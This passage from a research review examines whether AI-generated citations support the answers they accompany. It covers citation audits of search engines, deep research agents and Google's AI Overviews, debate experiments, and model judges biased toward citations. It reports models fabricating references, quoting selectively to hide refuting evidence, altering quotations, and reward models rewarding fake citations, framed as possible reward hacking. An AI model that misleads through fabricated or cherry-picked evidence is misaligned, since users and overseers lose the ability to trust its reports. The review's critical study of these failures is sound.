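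Raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to 115 factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest reward-model scores, the rates rose to about 90% and 80%.

Choosing the best of 64 candidates accounts for much of the result on factual questions. Only 50% of the same model's first answers were both plausible and supported. Some of the gain may have come from more convincing quotations rather than better answers, and these ratings can't separate the two.

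The comparison conditions are more informative about how people respond to irrelevant evidence. Menick and colleagues took the reference answers to the factual questions and paired them with different passages from Wikipedia:

| Evidence shown with the reference answer | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Passage chosen by a human annotator | 83.5% |
| Sentence most similar in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
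| First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| Random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

The answers were the same throughout, so the evidence must explain the differences. Raters didn't approve of an answer merely because it came with a quotation. The evidence also affected preference votes. An answer shown with the most similar sentence won 34.5% of its comparisons against the same answer shown with the annotator's passage, counting ties as half a win.

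This is close to the experiment that Search Arena lacks, because the answer stays fixed while the evidence changes. The result is encouraging for quotations, since people noticed irrelevant text when shown it. However, the researchers selected raters whose judgments matched their own and required them to judge support before voting. The annotator's passages were also usually longer than one sentence, and a random sentence is much easier to reject than an excerpt chosen to make a wrong answer look right.

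GopherCite did far worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also plausible and supported, that leaves at least

$$59.3 - 22.4 \approx 37\%$$

of answers that were plausible, supported and untruthful. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

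The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues partly blame the requirement to quote a source. Few people publish a page explaining that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so the system has little to quote in support of the true answer.

Asking raters about plausibility did catch some quotations that didn't answer the question. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that has them there, and quoted a page that included this claim. The answer didn't explain the cause, and raters marked it as supported but not plausible.

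Menick and colleagues also warn about cherry-picking. A quotation from a study can seem convincing to someone who doesn't know that several later studies failed to replicate it. They suggest using a second system to look for quotations against the answer.

### Excerpts for both answers

Two studies by another group showed people evidence for competing answers. The first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Professional writers chose up to three excerpts for each answer and wrote a short argument for it, and they earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their side. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, too little time to read the whole passage.

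Judges saw the story alone, the story with excerpts, or the story with excerpts and arguments. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately according to how they had chosen the wrong answer:

| Who had found the wrong answer tempting | Story alone | With excerpts | With excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers in a hurry | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Readers of the whole story | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
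| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Excerpts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, even though half of them favoured the wrong answer. Adding arguments gave no further benefit and may have done slight harm. Excerpts probably helped partly by speeding up the search, because clicking on one took the judge to that point in the story. The median time to answer fell from 69 seconds to 54. Judges could also always compare excerpts for the wrong answer with excerpts for the right one, which a person reading a single chatbot answer can't do.

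Each additional excerpt for an answer also raised the share of judges who chose it by 2.8 percentage points, or 4.2 points when arguments were present. This fits the idea that people treat the amount of evidence as a cue, though writers may have found more excerpts for answers that were easier to defend.

The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave 16 carefully selected judges five minutes per judgment and added a round of counter-arguments. Everyone saw excerpts, so the study measures only the effect of the arguments. Under the ordinary bonus scheme, judges who saw only excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%. After the counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time. None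 of these differences was statistically significant.

The same genuine excerpt can be quoted for both a right and a wrong answer. One question asked about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some passengers. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's line "My masters will be displeased with me if you arrive in a damaged condition". The writer for the wrong answer added that wanting captives undamaged is typical of bounty hunters, although the story never mentions any.

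### Verified quotations in debates

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions, but their judges couldn't see the story at all. In a debate, two language models argued for different answers. In a consultancy, one model argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Software checked the models' quotations against the story and labelled each one verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

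The labels can't explain why debate did better than consultancy, because both used them. They may have contributed to the improvement over no help, but that improvement also includes the effect of the arguments. Khan and colleagues tested quotations separately only with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was least accurate when the models could argue but not quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. The researchers point out that without verification, a model defending the wrong answer could invent a different story.

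No comparable test shows how the labels affected the human judges. But 81% of the 16 judges surveyed said they relied mostly on quotations, so the labels probably mattered to them too.

Verification doesn't prevent selective quotation. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract key evidence from a model arguing for the wrong answer. These models often quoted passages that seemed to help their case and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. When a judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, the judge couldn't tell whether none existed or the model was hiding it. A person reading one AI answer with one well-chosen quotation has the same problem.

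An opponent can solve this problem by quoting the missing passage, such as the sentence about bicycles in the bridge example. But the opponent has to find that passage, and in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the model defending the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

### Quotations from current models

Misquotation has become less common in the strongest models, at least when they are given the source. In an example from *RA-MTR* (2025), Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, was asked to extract a line from a George Herbert poem that begins "Sweet dews". It changed the words to "Sweet dewdrops", which it had taken from the surrounding text. Altered quotations have also appeared in AI answers about the news.

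Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on 222 computer-generated medical questions. Each model received sections of clinical guidelines and had to support every claim with a verbatim quotation. Software checked the wording, and a language model judged whether the quotations supported every point in the claim. The results for six of the models were:

| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
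|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 scored low mostly because they quoted too little, not because most of their claims were false. Nearly all the claims had at least partial support, and the last column shows that the guidelines usually contained the missing evidence.

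A citation that supports only part of a sentence can still mislead. *CiteEval* (2025) discusses a sentence about two kinds of network equipment, hubs and switches, with a citation that covers only the hub. A reader who sees that the first half is correct may trust the second half too.

Even when the judging model found full support, it had seen only the question, the claim and the quotations, not the rest of the guideline. It would probably have passed the answer about Harrow Bridge. The figures therefore measure how often quotations seem sufficient by themselves, not how often they misrepresent the source.

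Research on persuasion suggests that true statements can mislead people when they are chosen selectively. In an experiment from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told a model to argue for conspiracy theories using only true statements. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the conspiracy at all. When it did, the persuasive effect was 64% as large as without the restriction. The experiment didn't test quotations, but checking each quotation separately would also miss misleading selection.

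*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an analysis in which technically true but misleading statements were associated with 58% higher odds of successful persuasion. This evidence is weaker because flattery was the only tactic that predicted success in another analysis.

True but inapplicable text can mislead language models too, so having a model do the checking doesn't remove the problem. *MisleadQA* (2026) reports that such text led six models to a particular wrong answer on 29% of the questions they could otherwise answer. OLMo 2 13B was misled 73% of the time, and the other five averaged about 21%.

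Some newer systems check the context as well as the wording. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) includes instructions for a model that checks legal citations. The model must first confirm that the quoted words appear on the cited page, then decide whether that page supports the specific claim or only covers the same topic. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, an auditing model must confirm that it has checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. Software can require this confirmation but can't tell whether it is correct. For Harrow Bridge, the result would depend on whether the model read as far as June and understood that the closure overrode the engineers' report.

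## Audits of whether cited pages support the answer

Most people never open the cited pages, which would do little harm if those pages nearly always supported the answer. Researchers audit whether they do by asking a system a set of questions and comparing its answers with the pages it cites. Published rates of unsupported statements range from about one in ten to more than half, and both figures come from audits of the same Google product.

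### Four search engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four generative search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Some queries were old Google searches, some were questions that Reddit users had just posted, and some came from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. The 34 annotators, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, first had to pass a test on the guidelines. For each answer, an annotator did the following:

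1. rated from 1 to 5 how fluent the answer was and how helpful it seemed;
2. set aside the few sentences that needed no source;
3. judged whether the cited pages, taken together, fully supported each remaining sentence;
4. judged whether each citation gave full, partial or no support, and pasted in the passage that gave it.

Annotators rated each answer's helpfulness before checking any sources, so the rating resembles an ordinary user's impression. They spent about four minutes on an answer with citations. Three annotators each judged a sample of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed more than 82% of the time.

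| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Overlap with the cited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

(Overlap is a BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share.)

YouChat gave adequate sources for only one sentence in nine, which lowered the average recall to the 51.5% reported earlier. The other three engines averaged 65%. Recall was also higher for Google searches with a short factual answer (63.4%) than for the All Souls essay questions (44.3%). Liu and colleagues suspect that the engines write unsupported sentences when their search finds no page that answers the question.

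Engines with more precise citations seemed less helpful, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues attribute this to engines copying sentences from the pages they cite. The page nearly always supports a copied sentence, but the sentence may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately, but they were of little use as an answer.

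The example is convincing, but the correlation is weak evidence because it compares only four systems. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of −0.96 among four points is

$$\tanh\left(\text{artanh}(-0.96) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{4 - 3}}\right) \approx -0.999 \text{ to } 0.01$$

So the true relationship could be almost perfect or absent. The copying explanation also depends largely on Bing Chat. Across all four engines, overlap with the cited text correlates with precision at 0.80, but without Bing Chat the correlation is slightly negative.

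Liu and colleagues write that the responses that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations, but a pattern across engines doesn't establish that about individual responses. YouChat may have seemed helpful because its answers were well written, and within each engine the better-sourced answers may still have seemed more helpful.

### Unsupported statements in newer systems

The most recent large audit covers AI Overviews, Google's AI summaries. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations for which physicians wrote grading criteria. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

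Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a publicly available model that classifies whether a document supports a statement. It classified 47.1% of the cited statements as supported by a cited page. After correcting for the model's errors, they estimated the share at 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview recommended keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages did.

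A further 20.8% of the overviews' content was factual but uncited. Overviews with no sources were most common for the riskiest questions (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for the least risky).

Chat assistants that search the web show a similar pattern. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), citations supported 30% to 46% of claims. Pages that the assistant had found but not cited supported some of the other claims. A reader who checks only the citations could wrongly conclude that the assistant had no evidence for those claims.

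Medical answers had comparable problems at least a year earlier. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a study by Wu and colleagues (2025) that automatically checked medical references from seven models. Between 50% and 90% of the models' responses were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

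### Deep research agents

A deep research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations, so it has more chances to find good evidence but also more statements to support. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search engines and research agents on 303 questions in August 2025. More than half were debate questions with a slant, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. The rest came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

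The researchers had a language model compare every statement with every source the system listed, cited or not. They counted a statement as unsupported if none of the listed sources backed it. Citation accuracy is close to citation precision.

| System | Relevant statements with no support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
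| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, ordinary web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |

GPT-5's statements were much better supported in its research mode than with an ordinary search. The model, questions and judge were the same, which suggests that a longer search process can improve support. Even so, a typical report from that mode had about 124 relevant statements, so a 12.5% failure rate leaves about 15 unsupported.

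Some of these figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's research mode wrote about 30 statements per answer, of which 22.5% were relevant. If 97.5% of those had no support, an average answer contained

$$30.1 \times 0.225 \times 0.025 \approx 0.2$$

supported relevant statements. But it also contained about six citations, and at 58% accuracy, three or four of those must have pointed to a page that supported the statement. Both can be true only if nearly all the good citations were on statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The Copilot row has the same problem.

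The reporting shows other signs of mistakes. GPT-5's research mode scores exactly 87.5% on three different measures, and Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. The broad finding that research agents often cite pages that don't support their claims is probably right, but the rates for individual products are unreliable.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests of research agents, which give higher and lower scores. In a set of 100 PhD-level tasks from 2025, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, a 2026 test built from users' requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% on citation quality.

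### Invented references and real papers on the wrong subject

Fabricated references were once the most visible fault. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) describes an early test by Agrawal and colleagues in which error rates were over 70% for GPT-3 and under 50% for GPT-4. In a separate test of four models, more than 80% of references were fabricated for some types of publication.

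Systems with access to search or a database now invent far fewer references. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three openly available models on unsolved biomedical research questions. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, but one model, GLM-5.1, made up identification numbers, mostly for clinical trials. In *BizSage* (2026), the developers of a business research system checked 894 of its references and found none invented. Two rival systems had five and two invented references.

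A reference that exists can still be useless. In *OpenBioRQ*, a language model compared 4,649 real citations with the claims they were attached to:

| Model | Real citations | Full support | Partial support | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

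In the *BizSage* test, about 40% of the real citations from one rival, InternAgent-1.5, were to papers in unrelated fields. The test covers only 20 outputs per system, and its authors had an interest in the result. But it shows how a system could pass a check for invented references while citing irrelevant papers.

Audits of support can also miss invented links. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded about 15% of the web addresses because the page was behind a paywall or didn't exist. If the same share of GPT-5's citations in research mode were dead links, and those counted as failures, its accuracy would fall from 79% to about 67%.

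### News answers, altered quotations and weak sources

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers. According to the German international broadcaster DW, they did not know which assistant had written each one.

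Of these answers, 31% had a significant sourcing problem, which could mean an unsupported claim, no sources, or an unverifiable claim about a source. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%.

Two features of the study could have raised the rates. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led the assistant to credit a broadcaster with things it hadn't reported. Broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for readers, so they may have judged all AI answers harshly. Hiding the assistants' names wouldn't prevent that, though it does make the comparison between assistants fairer.

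A Radio France journalist asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as fact and added words to a quotation from it. It linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. A reader who opened the link could have seen that the video didn't support the answer, but only someone with the programme's transcript could have noticed the altered quotation.

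The test for support doesn't measure whether a source is reliable, and satire is an extreme case of one that isn't. Some audits therefore rate the sources separately. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews relied more on commercial health publishers, and less on government and academic sites, than the top search results did. The cited pages scored lower than the top results on four of six credibility criteria, such as having an identifiable qualified author, but these differences were at most a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small.

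Chat assistants also differ in the pages they choose. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) tested four assistants on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity used the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

An analysis by Oumi, the start-up behind HallOumi, adds another result for Google. Search Engine Land reports that the company ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. More than half of the correct AI Overviews linked to pages that didn't fully support them. Set beside the other audits, the figures look like a league table:

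| Audit | Systems | Judge | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4 search engines | People | Citations that support their sentence | 74.5% |
| EBU | 4 chat assistants | Journalists | Answers without a significant sourcing problem | 69% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 5 research agents | Language model | Citations that support their statement | 50% to 79% |
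| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews | HallOumi | Cited statements with support | 47% (57% corrected) |
| Oumi | AI Overviews | HallOumi | Correct answers with full support | 44% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 3 open models | Language model | Real citations with full support | 37% |

They aren't one, because each row measures something different. The data from Agnoli and colleagues show how much the choice of unit matters. Of the 24,060 statements in their overviews, 5,735 had support, 6,440 had a citation but no support, and 4,996 were factual with no citation. The published rate leaves out the uncited statements:

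$$\frac{5{,}735}{5{,}735 + 6{,}440} \approx 47\%$$

A measure closer to citation recall includes them:

$$\frac{5{,}735}{5{,}735 + 6{,}440 + 4{,}996} \approx 33\%$$

Judging whole answers is stricter still, because one unsupported statement can make an answer fail. If each statement has a 67% chance of being supported, an answer with two independent statements is fully supported only 45% of the time. Agnoli and colleagues report that 67% of statements were supported in Oumi's analysis. This may be so much higher than the 44% figure for answers because it counts statements individually.

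Partial support makes a similar difference. The result for *OpenBioRQ* is 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support counts too.

The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words, and support was lower for those that required more medical knowledge. Agnoli and colleagues discuss an earlier audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues, which found only 11% of claims unsupported. That audit used simpler questions and Grok 4.1 as the judge instead of HallOumi. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

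### Pages that auditors can't read, or that change

Auditors must decide how to score statements when paywalls or blocks keep them from reading a cited page. Agnoli and colleagues counted a statement as supported if any readable page backed it, and excluded it if none did and another page was unreadable. This is reasonable because the unreadable page might have contained the evidence, but it can exclude unsupported statements and never ones already found to be supported. The rule excluded 2,618 statements. Counting them all as unsupported would lower HallOumi's support rate from 47% to 39%, while counting them all as supported would raise it to 56%.

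Pages also change after a system cites them. One question in the EBU study asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. A news page may give a higher figure when the journalist checks it than when the assistant read it, and the journalist may then mark an accurate citation as wrong. Saving a copy of each page when the assistant answers would prevent this.

The same system can cite different pages from one attempt to the next. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 write answers again from the same search results, and whether it cited a given page changed in 15% of cases. This variation barely affects averages over thousands of answers, but it can matter in a test with 20 outputs per system or when a journalist reports a single bad answer.

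### How reliable the automated checkers are

People need minutes to check each answer, so most recent audits use models instead. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues made about 80,000 comparisons this way. On 100 of them, the model's judgments correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators. If about half the statements had support, that correlation means the judgments matched on roughly 81% of them. HallOumi's judgments also matched people's on 81 of 100 statements in the health audit.

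An error rate of 19% could cancel out if the mistakes went equally in both directions, but HallOumi's didn't. People judged 67 of the 100 statements supported, and HallOumi accepted only 51 of those (76%). It also accepted 3 of the other 33 (9%). If $p$ is the true share of supported statements, the share that HallOumi accepts should be

$$0.76p + 0.09(1 - p)$$

Setting this equal to the observed 47.1% and solving for $p$, with unrounded error rates, gives the corrected figure:

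$$p = \frac{0.471 - 0.091}{0.761 - 0.091} \approx 56.7\%$$

The formula also implies that a system with perfect citations would score only 76% on this checker, so the uncorrected 47% understates citation quality. The interval around the corrected score of 56.7% is wide because the correction relies on 100 statements.

A correction of this kind may be unreliable because it depends on the checker making the same mistakes everywhere. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) set a checker to catch 90% of bad citations, using examples that paired a claim with the wrong passage from the same paper. At the same setting, the checker caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported, which are harder to tell from supported ones.

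A checker can be too strict with a fair paraphrase and too lenient with a passage that almost supports the claim. The second mistake is more worrying because these near misses are also the citations most likely to satisfy a rater who only glances at them.

According to the same paper, checking only the beginning of a source to save computing time also inflates the measured rate of unsupported claims severalfold, because the evidence may come later. Results also depend on which model judges the citations. In *OpenBioRQ*, a GLM model marked 15.9% of citations as pointing to the wrong paper, while Claude Opus marked 10.6%.

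### Whether support has improved

Bing Chat's citation precision was 89.5% in a 2023 audit. In *DeepTRACE*, a 2025 audit, the three search engines, including Bing, had citation accuracies between 40% and 68%. This difference doesn't establish that citations got worse, because the later audit used slanted debate questions and a language model as the judge. A fair comparison would repeat the same test on a newer system, which few researchers have done.

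The BBC had tested the same four assistants in a study published in February 2025, before the wider project with the EBU. The share of BBC answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the second round. Thirty questions put to four assistants give at most 120 answers in the second round, so if the comparison used only those, the 37% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The improvement is probably real, particularly since the assistants refused fewer questions than before. However, the measure covers accuracy, context and opinion as well as sourcing, and the broadcasters had switched to the free versions of the assistants for the second round.

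No third round seems to have followed. The EBU announced in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research, and it was still using the October figures at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Oumi's analysis is a more direct test of support, and it points the other way. The company tested AI Overviews when they ran on Gemini 2 and again after Google moved them to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But among correct answers, the share without full support from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%, as reported in The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell:

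$$0.85 \times 0.63 \approx 54\% \qquad \text{to} \qquad 0.91 \times 0.44 \approx 40\%$$

The newly correct answers might be to obscure questions for which good pages are rare. That can't explain most of the change. If Gemini 3 had kept every answer that Gemini 2 got right, with the same support, and every additional correct answer had lacked support, the unsupported share would have risen only to

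$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.37 + 0.06}{0.91} \approx 41\%$$

Futurism reported that a Google spokesman said the study had "serious holes" and didn't reflect what people search for. The second objection is fair for the 56% figure, since few people search for SimpleQA questions, but it is weaker against the rise, because both rounds used such questions. HallOumi's tendency to reject statements that people accept is a better reason for caution. If Gemini 3 paraphrases more freely than Gemini 2, or writes longer answers, HallOumi may wrongly reject more of them, which could account for part of the rise.

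### Support and accuracy can come apart

Oumi's figures imply that a system can become more accurate while its citations get worse. Agnoli and colleagues found almost no connection between the two within a single system. They had GPT-4.1 grade each overview against the physicians' criteria, such as whether it gave the right warning signs. The correlation between that grade and the share of supported statements was 0.01. Among short questions it was 0.06, which is statistically significant but tiny.

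Measurement error must have weakened the correlation. An overview with citations had only about four statements that HallOumi could judge, so its support score is rough, and the grades contain errors too. Still, a strong relationship would probably have been visible in more than 3,000 answers.

Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, not significantly different from the 39.2% for those with citations. This resembles the earlier hypothetical case of a system that cites everything, so that its citations no longer indicate whether an answer is right. The comparison is confounded because uncited overviews were more common for high-risk questions, which earned higher grades, but it gives no reason to trust a health overview more because it has sources.

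One possible cause is that Gemini writes mainly from what it learned in training and attaches pages afterwards, as Wallat and colleagues suspected of Command R+. Another is that the pages themselves are out of date or disagree with medical consensus, so following them closely doesn't help. Agnoli and colleagues can't tell these causes apart, and suggest comparing the overviews with Gemini's answers to the same questions without access to search.

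## Model judges and reward models shown references

The automated checkers in those audits read the cited pages, but models that choose between answers usually don't. A model judge is a language model that replaces a human rater, mainly because it is cheaper and faster. It typically receives a question and two answers, including their references, and picks one. A reward model, which developers train on raters' votes, scores an answer from its text. Neither can open a link unless developers add that ability.

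This limits what a reward model can learn even from careful raters. Suppose raters compare cited answers with similar uncited ones and open every source. They choose the cited answer 60% of the time when its sources support it and 40% of the time when they don't. If 70% of the cited answers have support, and nothing in the text sets them apart from the rest, the reward model can only learn the average:

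$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 54\%$$

It therefore scores cited answers above uncited ones, including the unsupported answers that the raters mostly voted against.

### Invented references

Guiming Chen and colleagues showed in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) that fabricated citations could make model judges less accurate. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues tested six judges for twelve kinds of bias, including bias from fabricated citations. In one illustration, an answer wrongly claims that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and cites page 143 of an invented book on algorithms.

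Each judge compared two answers, then compared them twice more, once unchanged and once after another model had added a fake citation to one of them. The unchanged repeat is necessary because a judge's verdicts vary from run to run. The fake-citation test used 150 pairs of answers.

| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict with a fake citation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
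| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 points |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 point |

The rates in the third column are based on 150 pairs, so their margins of error are roughly 5 to 8 points. The fake citations clearly affected ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Qwen2, but the small differences for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo could be due to chance.

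The table counts changed verdicts in either direction, so it doesn't show that the fake citation always helped the answer containing it. The case studies suggest it often did, because judges gave the citations as a reason for their choice. Invented books and quotations changed more verdicts than invented web addresses.

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 both identified this kind of bias in 84% of cases when prompted to look for bias, an instruction that ordinary judging prompts don't include.

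### Links in otherwise identical answers

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied links alongside bold text, lists, emojis and other features of format. They collected 200 answers containing links, removed the links, and had GPT-4 Turbo and six smaller preference models compare the two versions. (A preference model is any model that scores or compares answers, including a reward model.)

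| Model | Share won by the version with links, counting ties as half |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.3% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 84.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 62.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 58.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 27.0% |

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result, which is a little strict because a working link is useful to the reader. But the small models that wrote most of these answers, such as Llama 3 8B, often produce web addresses that don't exist, and the comparison tested only whether links were present, not whether they worked.

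GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with links in 74.5% of pairs and called the rest ties. This seems to conflict with the earlier test, in which fake citations hardly affected the same model. The results probably differ because a link can decide the outcome when two answers are otherwise identical, but matters less when one is clearly better. Ye and colleagues similarly found across their tests that biases had more influence in the collection where the two answers were closer in quality.

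Attempts to reduce other biases didn't reliably fix the bias toward links. OffsetBias retrained FsfairX on data designed to remove several biases, but the share for links fell only from 64.5% to 62.0%. ArmoRM scores qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness separately, which Zhang and colleagues credit with reducing its format bias, but it is biased against links.

In existing collections of votes, GPT-4 favoured answers with links and people didn't. The human votes came from Chatbot Arena, where few answers contained links, and GPT-4 had judged different answers. The result for people is therefore compatible with the preference for citations in Search Arena, where nearly every answer came from a search system.

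This preference can penalize honest answers. In one example, a user asked for sentences from reliable sources such as *The Guardian* or *Forbes* that contained the phrase "There are great options". One model supplied a sentence for each publication but gave no URL for either. Another declined to provide exact excerpts. The first answer won, although the model may well have invented its sentences.

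A reward model can pick up a format bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues added pairs favouring lists to a training set that had none. These pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, but the share won by answers with lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. They tested only lists and bold text, so it is less certain how quickly a reward model would learn to favour links.

More recent work suggests that counting references would be enough to produce such a preference. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred answers from post-trained models (those trained further to follow instructions and please raters) over answers from models without that training 86% of the time. The post-trained models also fabricated far more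 references. Holding the number of citations constant showed that the preference model was rewarding quantity.

This shows what a careless evaluator would reward, but it doesn't measure how the reward models that companies use behave. A model given only surface features has to rely on them, whereas an ordinary reward model also sees the answer's content.

### Which citations judges prefer

Hou and colleagues compared researchers' votes with the choices of four openly available judges. Three were the general models Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B. The fourth, Skywork-Critic 70B, was trained to judge answers and ranked first on a test of reward models for systems that retrieve documents.

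The prompt asked the judges to consider "appropriate use of citations", but gave them only the question and the two answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, for 24,498 judgments per judge on the SciArena questions. The effects are in percentage points per standard deviation, as in the earlier table of human votes:

| Feature | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
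| Number of citations | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |
| Length | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |
| Content missing from the other answer | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

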